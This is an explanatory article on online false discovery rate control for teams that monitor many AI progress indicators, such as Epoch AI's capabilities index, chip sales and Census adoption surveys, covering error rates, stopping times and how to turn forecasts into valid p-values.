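# Online false discovery rate control when monitoring many AI indicators at once

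## What a dashboard of AI indicators tests, and why false alarms pile up

Online false discovery rate control is a set of statistical methods for people who run many tests one after another and have to act on each result before the later ones come in. The methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of a team's alarms that are false. They suit anyone who follows many indicators and wants to know when one changes course. Research groups, government statisticians and investors now follow AI this way, using figures on chip sales, training compute, benchmark scores and business adoption. A *series*, or indicator, is one such figure followed over time. A *break* is a real change in how a series behaves, such as a faster growth rate. Series also fluctuate when nothing has really changed, so a team that watches enough of them for long enough will see fluctuations that look like breaks.

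### A public dashboard and its sources

*Trends in AI* is a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. The dashboard was last updated on November 5, 2026, and opens with six headline figures. Four are growth rates: Epoch's own index of model capabilities rises 14 points a year, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year. The other two are the time needed to build a gigawatt-scale data center (about two years) and the capacity of the largest known one (equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips).

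A growth rate alone does not imply that anything has changed, but Epoch also reports two changes of pace on the same page. Its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The capacity that new chips add each quarter grew by a factor of about 6 a year in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Both comparisons imply that a series broke from its earlier trend, but the dashboard's text gives no interval or error rate for either.

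On the page behind the capabilities figure, Epoch AI fits one straight line to ten non-reasoning models and another to thirteen reasoning models, each of which held the record when it came out. It computes a 90% interval for each slope by refitting the lines to 500 resampled versions of the data. Chance is not a serious explanation for this break. The non-reasoning line, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144 points, while the best model of that month scored 162, and the prediction interval at the end of the non-reasoning line is only about five points wide on either side. But an interval for the slope of one series is little help in judging how often a person who scans a whole dashboard for changes of pace would find one by chance, because that depends on how many comparisons the person makes.

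The chip series shows how easily such comparisons go uncounted. Epoch AI checked the series for a second break and found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The count of comparisons should include this check as well as the ones that became headlines.

These series also update at very different rates. Chip sales figures come out quarterly. The capabilities index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, has no stated schedule and changes when new models or scores are added. Epoch's data file lists twelve models released in July 2026 alone, although reasoning models set a new record only every seven or eight weeks. Epoch fits the whole index jointly, so the scores of old models, and comparisons between them, can shift slightly even when nobody has retested them.

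The U.S. Census Bureau tracks AI adoption through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks American firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes the change beneath its adoption chart. A test that runs across the change may well raise an alarm because of the new wording rather than a change in adoption. It is sensible to start a new series at that date, as Poleg does in the chart *AI adoption by firm size*, which leaves out data from the older wording.

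One survey question can produce enough indicators to fill a dashboard. Poleg's chart splits the answers into seven groups by number of employees. With two questions and 26 survey rounds a year, that makes 364 readings annually, not counting the geographic and subsector detail that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) also offers. The Bureau's article on the spring figures reports which size groups and sectors changed significantly and which did not, but mentions no adjustment for the number of groups compared.

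### What one test does

To test a series for a break, an analyst starts with a *null hypothesis*, the statement under test, which here is that the series still follows its earlier trend. The analyst then computes a *p-value*, the probability of a reading at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose an index has been rising 2 points a month, with a typical scatter around that trend (a standard deviation) of 1 point. This month it rises 4.1 points, which is 2.1 standard deviations above trend. If the scatter follows a bell curve, an index whose trend hasn't changed will land at least that far from it, in either direction, in about 3.6% of months, so the p-value is 0.036.

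The analyst also needs a rule for acting on the p-value. The *test level* is the p-value at or below which a test raises an *alarm*, meaning that the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and declares a break. The customary level is 5%, which is mostly a convention. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) retell a professor's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and that people use it because colleges taught it to them. At that level the invented index raises an alarm, which is true if the index's growth has changed and false if the index just had a noisy month. The analyst can also miss a real break if the p-value stays above the level.

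If the model of the scatter is right, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm on an unchanged series 5% of the time. People often misread the level as the chance that a given alarm is false, and Wasserstein and Lazar warn against this reading. A p-value describes the data on the assumption that nothing has changed, so it cannot also be the probability that nothing has changed.

### Forty series, read once a month

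The two quantities can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team follows 40 series, takes one reading of each every month, and tests every reading at the 5% level. That makes 480 tests a year.

Assume first that nothing ever changes, that the series are independent, and that each month's test depends only on that month's new reading. The probability that one series raises no false alarm in a given month is 0.95. The probability that none of the forty does is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is about 87%.

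On average the team gets 2 false alarms a month (40 × 0.05), or 24 a year. About one month in three has three or more. The probability of a full year without a false alarm is roughly one in 50 billion. Real AI series tend to move together, which bunches the false alarms into fewer months. This lowers the 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, but the expected number stays at 24 a year.

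Now suppose two of the forty series really break each year, each break shows up in a single monthly reading, and the test catches it with probability 0.8.

| | Tests a year | Chance of an alarm per test | Expected alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series unchanged | 478 | 0.05 | 23.9 (false) |
| Series has broken | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 (true) |
| All | 480 | | 25.5 |

The team can expect 25.5 alarms, of which 23.9 (about 94%) are false.

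Most of the alarms are false because real breaks are rare compared with tests. The test misses a fifth of the breaks, but even if it caught both breaks every year, 92% of the alarms would still be false. With the original test and twenty real breaks a year instead of two, the team would expect 16 true alarms and 23 false ones, and the false share would drop to 59%. The false share under the same 5% rule therefore depends on how often real breaks occur, which the team does not know in advance.

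### Many series and many looks

The 480 tests come from multiplying 40 by 12, and each factor causes trouble independently of the other.

Monitoring many series can produce false alarms even within a single month. The team has forty p-values at once, and the more series it follows, the more likely it is that at least one will look odd by chance. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on how people read charts, introduces the problem with ten datasets that contain no real effect. If each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

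A team that follows only one series avoids the problem of testing many indicators, but false alarms still accumulate over repeated readings. If the series hasn't changed and each monthly reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of a year without one is 0.95¹², or 0.54. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 46% in a year and 95% in five years.

The chance of a false alarm therefore depends on how often a source publishes. Under the same assumptions, and again at the 5% level, an unchanged quarterly series such as chip sales has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, while an unchanged line from the two-weekly Census survey has a 74% chance. The difference comes entirely from the number of tests, which is 26 a year for the adoption survey and four for chip sales. More frequent data can reveal a break sooner, but a team that tests each release at a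 fixed 5% will also get more false alarms.

The two problems also differ in what the team knows when it has to decide. Within one month, it can rank all forty p-values and judge each against the rest. Across months, it must decide about March in March, without April's p-values and usually without a set end date for monitoring. A correction that needs the complete list of tests will not work in this situation, which is called "online" testing.

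### Tests that nobody wrote down

Few teams compute 480 p-values. It is more common to look over the charts, notice one that seems off, and examine that one properly.

Something like this may have happened with the Census survey in 2025. That September, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote that the data were starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption at large companies (Fortune, 2025). ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reports that AI use at firms with more than 250 employees fell from just under 14% to 12% over the summer, while the general trend was upward. Slok may have been right, and later figures do not settle the matter, because the 37% that the Census Bureau reported for the largest firms in spring 2026 answers a broader, reworded question. But the large-firm line was one of several in the survey, and it stood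 out because it had moved against the others. If seven independent lines are each tested at 5% and none has changed, at least one still raises a false alarm in 30% of survey rounds.

The same reasoning applies to the forty-series team. Suppose an analyst looks at all forty charts, tests only the most striking series and gets a p-value of 0.02. The analyst ran one test, but would have tested a different series if its chart had stood out. An alarm therefore goes out whenever the most extreme of the forty readings has a p-value of 0.05 or less. When nothing has changed, that happens in 87% of months, exactly as often as if the analyst had computed all forty p-values.

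The 0.02 is the chance that this series, if named beforehand and unchanged, would stray so far. But the series was picked for being the most extreme of forty, and the chance that the most extreme of forty unchanged series would stray at least that far is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. In half of all months in which nothing happens, the smallest of the forty p-values is below 0.017. (This assumes that the viewer picks out the series with the smallest p-value. A less reliable viewer would raise somewhat fewer false alarms but also miss more real breaks.) Wasserstein and Lazar point out that an analyst who chooses what to present based on the results has a multiple testing problem even without running multiple tests, and should disclose how many hypotheses were considered.

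Experiments suggest that experienced readers of charts allow for this by instinct only in part. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had people explore synthetic data and report what they found. The researchers knew which patterns were real, and more than 60% of the reported insights were false. Those participants had no particular reason to be careful, so Sarma and colleagues paid theirs for accuracy. Their 180 participants looked at screens of 12, 16 or 20 charts, each showing profits from a sample of stores in one sales region, and marked the regions they believed were profitable on average. The scoring penalized false picks heavily enough that participants did best by keeping them below a quarter of all picks.

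How well people did depended on what the charts showed. Those who saw an average with an interval around it wrongly marked 14 or 15 of every 100 charts. Separate tests with no correction would have wrongly marked 19 to 22, and a standard correction for multiple tests only 1 to 4. People who saw just the raw data points did worse than the uncorrected tests. In every group, false picks made up more than the intended quarter of all picks. The interval group's error rate stayed flat as the screen went from 12 charts to 20, though a proper correction becomes stricter as the number of charts grows. The participants were online recruits reading about shops, so the exact rates will not carry over to a team of AI analysts, but the advantage of showing intervals probably will. That is a reason to put intervals on a dashboard whatever else the team decides.

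The analysis of a single series can also contain hidden comparisons. If an analyst tries several dates for a break and keeps the one that fits best, each date tried counts as a comparison, and so does each curve tried and each choice of which data points to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the report behind the 14-against-6 comparison, gives an unusually full account of its search. Epoch took four measures of capability, prepared the data for each in four ways and fitted eight candidate curves to each version, for a total of 128 fits. Because Epoch reports the size of the search, readers can judge the result. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration and the fourth showed none, and Epoch published all four results. It also states that its way of ranking the curves is not a formal statistical test. An earlier Epoch analysis of the same index had dated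 the change to April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both analyses found that progress sped up, but they differ on when and from what rate, roughly as one should expect when analysts have some freedom over where to split the data.

An analyst who spots something odd can test it soundly in two ways. The first is to treat it as a hunch and test it on later readings, which for a monthly series means waiting at least a month. This counts as a single test because the analyst chose the series before those readings arrived. The second is to count every chart that could have caught the analyst's eye and correct for all of them. Zgraggen and colleagues found that this can work about as well as checking against a separate dataset, provided the count includes the charts that prompted no remark. For the forty-series team, the count is 480 a year, even if the team computes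 only three p-values.

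## The error rates a monitoring team can limit

Once a team has counted its tests, it has to decide which error rate to limit. One team may want to avoid even a single false alarm, because a retraction would be embarrassing. Another may accept a few false alarms as long as most of its alarms are right. The choice also depends on when the team reports, because a limit that holds on a date fixed in advance can fail if the team publishes as soon as an alarm goes off.

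### One invented year under seven measures

Let R(t) be the number of alarms up to month t, and V(t) the number of those that are false. The *false discovery proportion*, FDP(t), is V(t) divided by R(t), or zero if there are no alarms yet. Nobody can observe V(t) at the time, and Xu and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* that it can take years of follow-up to learn which discoveries were real. An error rate is therefore an average or a probability over all the ways the data could have turned out. A team limits it by using a rule proven to keep it low.

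The table shows seven measures for an invented year with twelve alarms, one a month. The alarms in February, May and November are false. The other nine mark real breaks, far more than the two a year in the forty-series example. P stands for a probability and E for an average, while V and R without a date are the totals at the end of the year. Most of the formulas appear in the review *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022).

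| Error rate | Formula | Score for the invented year |
|---|---|---|
| Familywise error rate (FWER) | P(V ≥ 1) | 1, because at least one alarm was false |
| Per-family error rate (PFER) | E[V] | 3 |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | E[V / max(R, 1)] | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Marginal FDR | E[V] / E[max(R, 1)] | adds 3 to the upper average and 12 to the lower |
| False discovery exceedance, threshold 30% | P(FDP(t) ≥ 0.30 in some month) | 1, because the share reached 50% in February |
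| SupFDR | E[highest FDP(t) over all months] | 0.50 |
| Average run length (ARL) | E[time to the first alarm], if nothing ever changes | none, because some series did change |

The FWER score would be the same with one false alarm or twelve, and the PFER score would still be 3 without the nine true alarms. Only the measures based on the share of alarms that are false take true alarms into account.

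SupFDR and exceedance also depend on the order of true and false alarms. By February, one of the two alarms had been false, a share of 50%. True alarms lowered the share to 25% by April, May's false alarm raised it to 40%, and it ended the year at 25%. A peak based on two alarms is weak evidence of a bad rule. Xu and Ramdas, who introduced SupFDR, let the user apply the limit only after a chosen number of alarms, because a rule can find more of the real effects when the limit starts later. In their simulations, the limit on exceedance applied only from the thirtieth alarm. A team with twelve alarms a year would reach that point halfway through its third year.

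Marginal FDR can differ widely from FDR, although the two look almost the same. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with one alarm, which is false, and the other half are busy, with nineteen alarms, one of them false. FDR is the average of the two false shares, 100% and 5.3%, which is 53%. Marginal FDR is the average number of false alarms (1) divided by the average number of alarms (10), which is 10%. A team with this record could truthfully report a marginal FDR of 10% even though every alarm it raises in a quiet year is false. Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, warn that the gap can be large when results vary a lot from one run to the next. Robertson and colleagues treat marginal FDR as a fallback for cases where nobody has proved a limit on FDR itself.

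Exceedance addresses a different weakness of averages. An FDR of 10% could describe a team that gets 10% of its alarms wrong every year, or one that has no false alarms for nine years and only false alarms in the tenth. Javanmard and Montanari note that the actual share of false alarms can be well above its average when alarms are few, and Robertson and colleagues note that this can also happen when tests are strongly correlated. A dashboard of AI indicators is likely to have both few alarms and strongly correlated tests.

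### When FDR allows little more than FWER

If no series has changed, every alarm is false, so the false share is 1 when there are any alarms and 0 when there are none. The average of this share, the FDR, is therefore the probability of at least one alarm, which is also the FWER. In the forty-series example, with every test at the 5% level and nothing changing, both rates are 87% in any month.

The two measures are also close when there are few alarms. If a report never contains more than one alarm, FDR and FWER are equal. If it never contains more than two, any false alarm makes up at least half of the alarms reported, so FDR is at least half of FWER. A team that holds FDR to 10% then has at most a 20% chance of reporting anything false. If a report can contain up to twelve alarms, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 120%, so it no longer limits that chance. FDR became popular in fields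 like genomics, where one study may test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants and a few false leads among many good ones do little harm.

How much looser a limit on FDR is than the same limit on FWER depends on how many series really break. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) use the fact that if at most q series break, false alarms make up at least 1/(q + 1) of any report that contains one. For the forty-series team, with two real breaks a year, that is a third. Limiting FDR to 10% therefore also limits the chance of any false alarm in the year's report to 30%, which is at most three times the chance the team would accept by limiting FWER to 10%.

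### Average run length and the conflict with FDR

People who monitor machines and sensors usually use a different measure, the average run length (ARL), which is how long a rule runs on average before it raises a false alarm if nothing ever changes. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe the standard aim as minimizing detection delay while keeping the ARL at or above a target.

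An ARL that is acceptable for one series can mean frequent false alarms across a dashboard. A monthly test at the 5% level has an ARL of 20 months on a single series, but across forty independent series the average wait for the first false alarm is about five weeks. Raising that average to roughly a year would require an ARL of 480 months, or forty years, for each series. Even then, the first false alarm would come within nine months more often than not, because a few very long waits pull the average up. As Halme and Koivunen note, setting an ARL for each series separately amounts to limiting the number of false alarms in a given period. In this example, that number is one a year on average.

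Dandapanthula and Ramdas (posted January 2025, revised October 2026) prove that any rule with a finite ARL, however long, has a worst-case FDR and FWER of one if the team is free to choose when it reports. The worst case covers every possible pattern of changes and all *stopping times*, which are moments of reporting chosen from the data seen so far, such as the first alarm or the fifth.

To prove this, suppose nothing ever changes. If the average wait for the first alarm is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually, because any chance of waiting forever would make the average infinite. If the team reports at that first alarm, the report contains at least one alarm, and every alarm in it is false. The false share is then certain to be 1, and the probability of at least one false alarm is also 1.

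A longer ARL does not help. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give the example of a rule that takes 10,000 observations on average to raise its first false alarm. For monthly data that is more than 800 years, yet every detection reported at that alarm is still false.

False alarms remain a problem even when some series do change. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent series, half of which shifted at observation 101, and stopped a published monitoring rule at its first alarm. On average, 62% of the changes reported at that alarm were false. When the shift came at observation 251, the average was 82%, because the rule had longer to raise a false alarm before any series changed.

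A team could also limit the average FDR instead of the worst case. It would specify how often it expects breaks, as a Bayesian analyst does, and average the FDR over those expectations. The same experiments include two such rules, both designed to keep the average FDR of a first report below 5% when changes arrive as expected. In runs where nothing changed, one had an FDR of 2.9% at its first report and the other 95%. The second result is consistent with the design, since a world without any changes was very unlikely under the assumed frequencies. But it shows how much the FDR can depend on a guess about how often breaks happen, and AI series have little history on which to base that guess.

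A rule that keeps FDR below one at every stopping time must have some chance of never raising an alarm when nothing changes, so its ARL is infinite. Halme and Koivunen describe rules that achieve a limit of this kind by requiring more evidence the longer monitoring goes on. As a result, these rules take a long time to detect breaks that come late.

### Fixed dates and dates chosen from the data

Many methods limit FDR at each fixed date. The guarantee holds if a team decides in January to report on June 30 regardless of the data, but not if it reports in whichever month the first alarm appears.

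Suppose a dashboard shows only the series flagged this month, and that when nothing has changed, each month has an independent 10% chance of at least one flag. The FDR on any date chosen in advance is then 10%. But a team that waits for a flag before reporting selects a month in which an error has occurred, so its chance of publishing a false report within 24 months is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the effect with the same published rule, which Gandy and Lau proposed in 2013 to limit FDR at each fixed date. The limit here was 5%. In runs without any changes, the rule's FDR was close to that limit at observations 100, 200 and 400 (5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7%), but it was 91% at the first alarm.

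Things are different if the dashboard never removes an alarm from its log. When no indicator ever changes, the log's FDR on a given date is the chance that it contains any alarm by then. If that chance is at most 10% on every date, however late, the chance that the rule ever raises an alarm is also at most 10%. A team that reports at the first alarm would therefore make a false report in at most 10% of such cases.

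The problem returns once the log contains true alarms. Suppose the January test covers an unchanged series and has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Nine real breaks follow, one a month, and the rule detects all of them. By November the log has nine true alarms, so the rule can test unchanged series loosely enough to add one false alarm with probability 0.9. FDR is at most 10% on every fixed date. But if the team publishes in January when there is an alarm and otherwise waits until November, 10% of the time it publishes a report whose only alarm is false. The rest of the time, the expected share of false alarms in its report is 9%, which brings its overall FDR to about 18%.

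Independence between series on each fixed date doesn't fix this. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (De Heide, 2026) constructs an example with two unchanged series whose p-values are independent of each other on every fixed date. Each series' p-value also remains valid when the analyst chooses the date from the data. Yet a standard correction with a 10% limit has an FDR of 10.2% at the first alarm. The excess is tiny, but it rules out a general guarantee. It arises because strong readings on one series at one date exclude strong readings on the other at the next, so the overall chance of an alarm is nearly the sum of the separate chances.

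Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024) compare the possible guarantees in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*. The weakest guarantee limits FDR on every fixed date. A stronger one limits it at every stopping time, and a limit on SupFDR is stronger still. If the average of the *highest* false share is at most 10%, then the average share at any chosen moment is also at most 10%, however the team chose the moment. But a limit of α on FDR at every stopping time implies only that SupFDR is at most α(1 + log(1/α)), where log is the natural logarithm. For α = 10%, this bound is about 33%.

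An example from de Heide shows where the gap comes from. One series has changed and another has not, and the rule initially flags both, so the share of flags that are false is 50%. A coin toss then decides which flag to keep. Afterwards the false share is either 100% or zero, so the average is still 50% whenever the team reports. But the highest false share over time is 100% half the time and 50% otherwise, so its average, the SupFDR, is 75%. SupFDR is the right measure for a team whose readers may quote its results from the time when the false share was highest.

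Older online methods offer weaker guarantees. LORD and its best-known relatives adjust each test level based on earlier alarms. According to Xu and Ramdas, these methods' original guarantees at stopping times covered only marginal FDR. The guarantees for FDR itself applied at fixed dates and required independent p-values.

Evidence that is valid for one series can lose its guarantee when a team looks at all its series before deciding when to report. An analyst may have evidence for a break in chip sales that is valid under any stopping rule based on chip sales alone. If the dashboard also carries a supplier's early figures that reveal next month's chip sales, the team can use them to decide when to stop, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that evidence built one series at a time remains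 valid if the series are independent. It also gives a weaker sufficient condition, which is roughly that past readings of the other series carry no hidden information about the next reading of this one.

### Error over patience

Since a finite ARL and a fixed limit on FDR can't both hold at every stopping time, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose letting the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. Their measure is *error over patience* (EOP). For a report at stopping time τ, it is

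error at τ / E[τ],

where the error can be FDR, FWER or PFER and E[τ] is the expected monitoring time. The EOP of a rule is the largest value this ratio can take over all patterns of changes and all stopping times with a finite average.

If a rule has an EOP of at most α, its error is at most α × B however the team chooses its reporting date, as long as that date comes within B months on average. The team can therefore find the α it needs by dividing the error it can accept by the number of months it expects to monitor. For an FDR of at most 10% over 24 months, α is 0.10/24, or about 0.0042 a month. The team can then report at the first alarm, at the third, or when its funding runs out, provided that it stops by month 24.

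The deadline is essential because the permitted error grows with the expected wait for the first alarm, which may be very long if nothing changes. At a level of 0.0042, the ceiling on FDR is 20% for an expected duration of four years and 100%, which is no limit at all, for twenty. When nothing ever changes, FDR at the first alarm is 1, so the ratio at that moment is 1/ARL, and keeping it at or below 0.0042 requires an ARL of at least 240 months. The team can therefore have a finite ARL and still limit error, but only within a chosen period.

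Unlike a limit on ARL alone, an EOP limit also applies when some series have changed. Suppose the team reports only when five series are flagged at once, and at most two series ever really change. At least three of the five flags (60%) are then false. If the FDR version of EOP is limited to 0.0042, the average time until such a report must be at least 144 months. Under the same limit on the PFER version, which counts false alarms rather than measuring their share, the minimum is 720 months.

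A team can get the same protection more crudely by taking a rule that limits FDR at each fixed date and running it at 0.0042 in each of the 24 months. The monthly limits add up to 10%, so FDR is at most 10% no matter which month the team picks. However, this makes the rule stricter than it needs to be. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tightened the Gandy–Lau rule in this way, aiming for 5% over 400 observations, and when nothing changed, its first report was false in only 0.4% of runs. A rule designed for EOP came closer to the 5% limit, at 2.7%.

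An EOP limit doesn't control the share of alarms that are false in the report the team publishes. If nothing has changed, every alarm in a report is false, and the limit only makes reports with alarms rare. EOP divides the average false share by the average run length, so limiting it doesn't limit the average of each run's false share divided by that run's length.

The guarantee also covers only the series flagged at the moment of the report. The share of false flags can be higher in a log of every flag the rule has ever raised. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow each series a single change and leave open how to account for errors that build up over repeated changes or successive decisions. This matters for AI indicators because a series such as chip sales may slow down more than once.

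## Turning each AI series into a p-value or an e-value

A limit on any error rate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. For AI indicators, producing that evidence is probably the hardest part, and much of the literature on online testing leaves it to the user. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) separates building a forecasting model that yields p-values from choosing the test levels, and takes the model as given. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (Gang, Sun and Wang, 2020) assumes that the analyst knows how ordinary readings scatter and that the scatter is the same at every date, but a team with two years of quarterly chip figures doesn't know the scatter or whether it stays the same.

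### From a forecast to a p-value

The basic idea in Rebjock and colleagues is to forecast each reading from the earlier ones and then measure how surprising the actual reading is. For a monitoring team this comes to four steps:

1. Before the new reading comes out, choose the trend, the dates to fit it on, and the direction of break that matters.
2. Forecast the next reading from past readings only. The forecast has to be a full probability distribution, because a single number gives no way to judge the size of a miss.
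3. When the reading z arrives, look up F(z), the probability that the forecast gave to a reading of z or lower.
4. If only high readings matter, compute the one-sided p-value 1 − F(z). If only low readings matter, use F(z). If both matter, compute the two-sided p-value 2 × min(F(z), 1 − F(z)).

Rebjock and colleagues give the example of a computing service where only high usage should trigger an alert. A team that cares only about acceleration can likewise use a one-sided test. But if it picks the direction after seeing the reading, it needs the two-sided formula, or its false alarm rate doubles.

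The dates of the data matter as much as the formula for the p-value or e-value. Epoch AI reports that growth in AI chip sales slowed from 0.78 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year in 2023 to 0.40 a year (2.5-fold) since 2024. A trend line that starts in 2023 is steeper than one that starts in 2024, so growth at the recent pace would look like a slowdown when measured against the first. Epoch AI published the 2.5-fold estimate in *Data Insights* on October 29, 2026, and only data from quarters it had not yet seen can test that estimate fairly.

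In an invented example with that growth rate, the team uses base-10 logarithms of sales so that steady percentage growth becomes a straight line and a 10% error is the same size at any level of sales. Growth of 0.40 a year on this scale is 0.10 a quarter, or 26%. The team forecasts each reading as the previous one plus 0.10 and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 12%.

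The next reading is 0.21 above the last, a rise of 62%. It is 0.11 above the forecast, or 2.2 standard deviations, so F(z) is 0.986. The one-sided p-value for unusually fast growth is 0.014, and the two-sided value is 0.028.

If the forecast error were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the same reading would have a one-sided p-value of 0.085 and would not raise an alarm at the 5% level. Testing a growth rate therefore requires an error margin.

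### Two null hypotheses that are easy to confuse

The p-value of 0.014 tests the null hypothesis that *this quarter's reading fits the trend*. Each new reading brings a new hypothesis, so the forty-series team has 480 a year. An alarm applies only to the reading that triggered it. If a chipmaker ships a backlog in one quarter, that quarter can be a real anomaly even if the next one is ordinary.

The team may care more about a different null hypothesis, that *this series has not changed up to now*. There are forty of these hypotheses, however long monitoring lasts, and the team retests each one whenever a new reading comes in. Once a series has broken from its original trend, its no-change hypothesis stays false. Robertson and colleagues use "sequential testing" only for this repeated testing of one hypothesis as data accumulate, and "online testing" for testing a stream of different hypotheses.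 They call a combination of the two "doubly sequential".

Whether a team tests single readings or pools them has a large effect on which breaks it can find. Suppose annual growth in the invented series rises from 2.5-fold to fourfold, or from 0.40 to 0.60 in log10 units. Each quarterly reading is then one standard deviation above its forecast on average. A one-sided test of a single reading at the 5% level has a 26% chance of detecting this. At the 0.1% level, which is more typical after correction, the chance is 1.8% and the average wait for an alarm is 55 quarters. Pooling ten quarters of readings after the break gives the team about an even chance of an alarm at the same 0.1% level.

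The two hypotheses also need different corrections. Testing single readings requires a rule that sets a significance level for each hypothesis in an endless stream. If we instead test whether each series has changed, we only need to correct across forty series, but the evidence must remain valid when we check a series repeatedly.

If a team recomputes a no-change p-value every month and enters the results into a rule meant for separate hypotheses, one break in March can count as a new discovery in April, May and June. These extra true alarms lower the share of alarms that are false, so the rule allows more false alarms on other series, even though the team has found only one break.

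### Why AI series are hard to forecast

Most methods for detecting anomalies come from fields with long, regular data series, such as server traffic. AI series are short, and many update when a company releases a model. The thirteen reasoning models that set records on Epoch AI's capabilities index from September 2024 to June 2026 came out 16 to 104 days apart. A team that reads the index at the end of each month would have seen no new record in nine of the 21 months after the first record, and increases of 0.3 to 6 points in the other twelve.

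A bell curve centered on the average monthly gain of 1.2 points is a bad fit for monthly changes in a running record. It allows for falls, which can't happen unless Epoch refits the index, and it doesn't allow for the many months with no change. Simulating the releases that set the record works better. For each simulated month, the team draws the number of releases and a score for each, then keeps the highest score so far. The one-sided p-value is the share of simulated months in which the record rises by at least as much as it actually did.

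Such a forecast also shows that one month provides little evidence about a slowdown. If 43% of ordinary months (nine out of 21) bring no record, a month without one has a p-value of 0.43. Assuming that months are independent, three in a row have a probability of 8%, and it takes a fourth to bring that below 5%.

Records also partly reflect luck in measurement. The index gives Claude Fable 5, the June record holder, 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, has 161.6 points and an interval almost as wide. If two models are equally capable and each score has an independent error of about 2 points, the higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average, which is about a month's growth. The upward bias grows as more models compete for the record, so a burst of releases can look like acceleration.

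Small benchmarks are noisy too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a newsletter post, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, only four of them in both runs. A record that rests on one additional problem could easily be due to luck in a single run.

### A benchmark at its ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, is a good example of a series that has reached its ceiling. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch declared it saturated in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had just solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch counts a problem as solved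 once any model has solved it in any attempt, so every problem counted as solved even though Astra's own score was 97.6%.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the set now has 43 problems, two of them public. Scores normally rest on the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points and Astra is one problem short of a perfect score. A straight line through the 5% and 97.6% scores rises 6.6 points a month, which gives forecasts of 104% for October 2026 and 117% for December. Scores can't exceed 100%, so every later score will fall below this line. The team will eventually get an alarm for a slowdown that comes entirely from this limit, and the limit will also hide any real acceleration.

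When a model gets a perfect score, F(z) is 1 because no score can be higher. The one-sided formula 1 − F(z) then gives a p-value of zero, even if everyone expected a perfect score. For scores that move in steps, the right one-sided p-value is the forecast probability of a score *at least* as high as the one seen. With this p-value, a test at the 5% level never raises an upward alarm when the forecast probability of a perfect score is above 5%.

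A sensible policy is to retire a benchmark series at a score chosen in advance, say 85%, and start a harder one. Epoch has already added harder sets, including one based on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 量子位 reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems in that set. But a slowdown is hard to detect in a series that starts so close to zero, and a new series has no history from which to estimate a trend.

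### What makes a p-value valid

A p-value is *valid* if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it is at or below x is at most x, for every x between 0 and 1. For online testing, Rebjock and colleagues require this to hold regardless of earlier alarms.

That stronger condition can easily fail for AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast of steady growth will miss in the same direction several quarters in a row, so one false alarm makes another more likely.

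P-values that are slightly too small do limited harm. Robertson and colleagues note that if the probability of a p-value at or below x is at most x(1 + ε), the standard online algorithms limit FDR to α(1 + ε) instead of α. With a 10% target and ε = 0.2, the limit becomes 12%.

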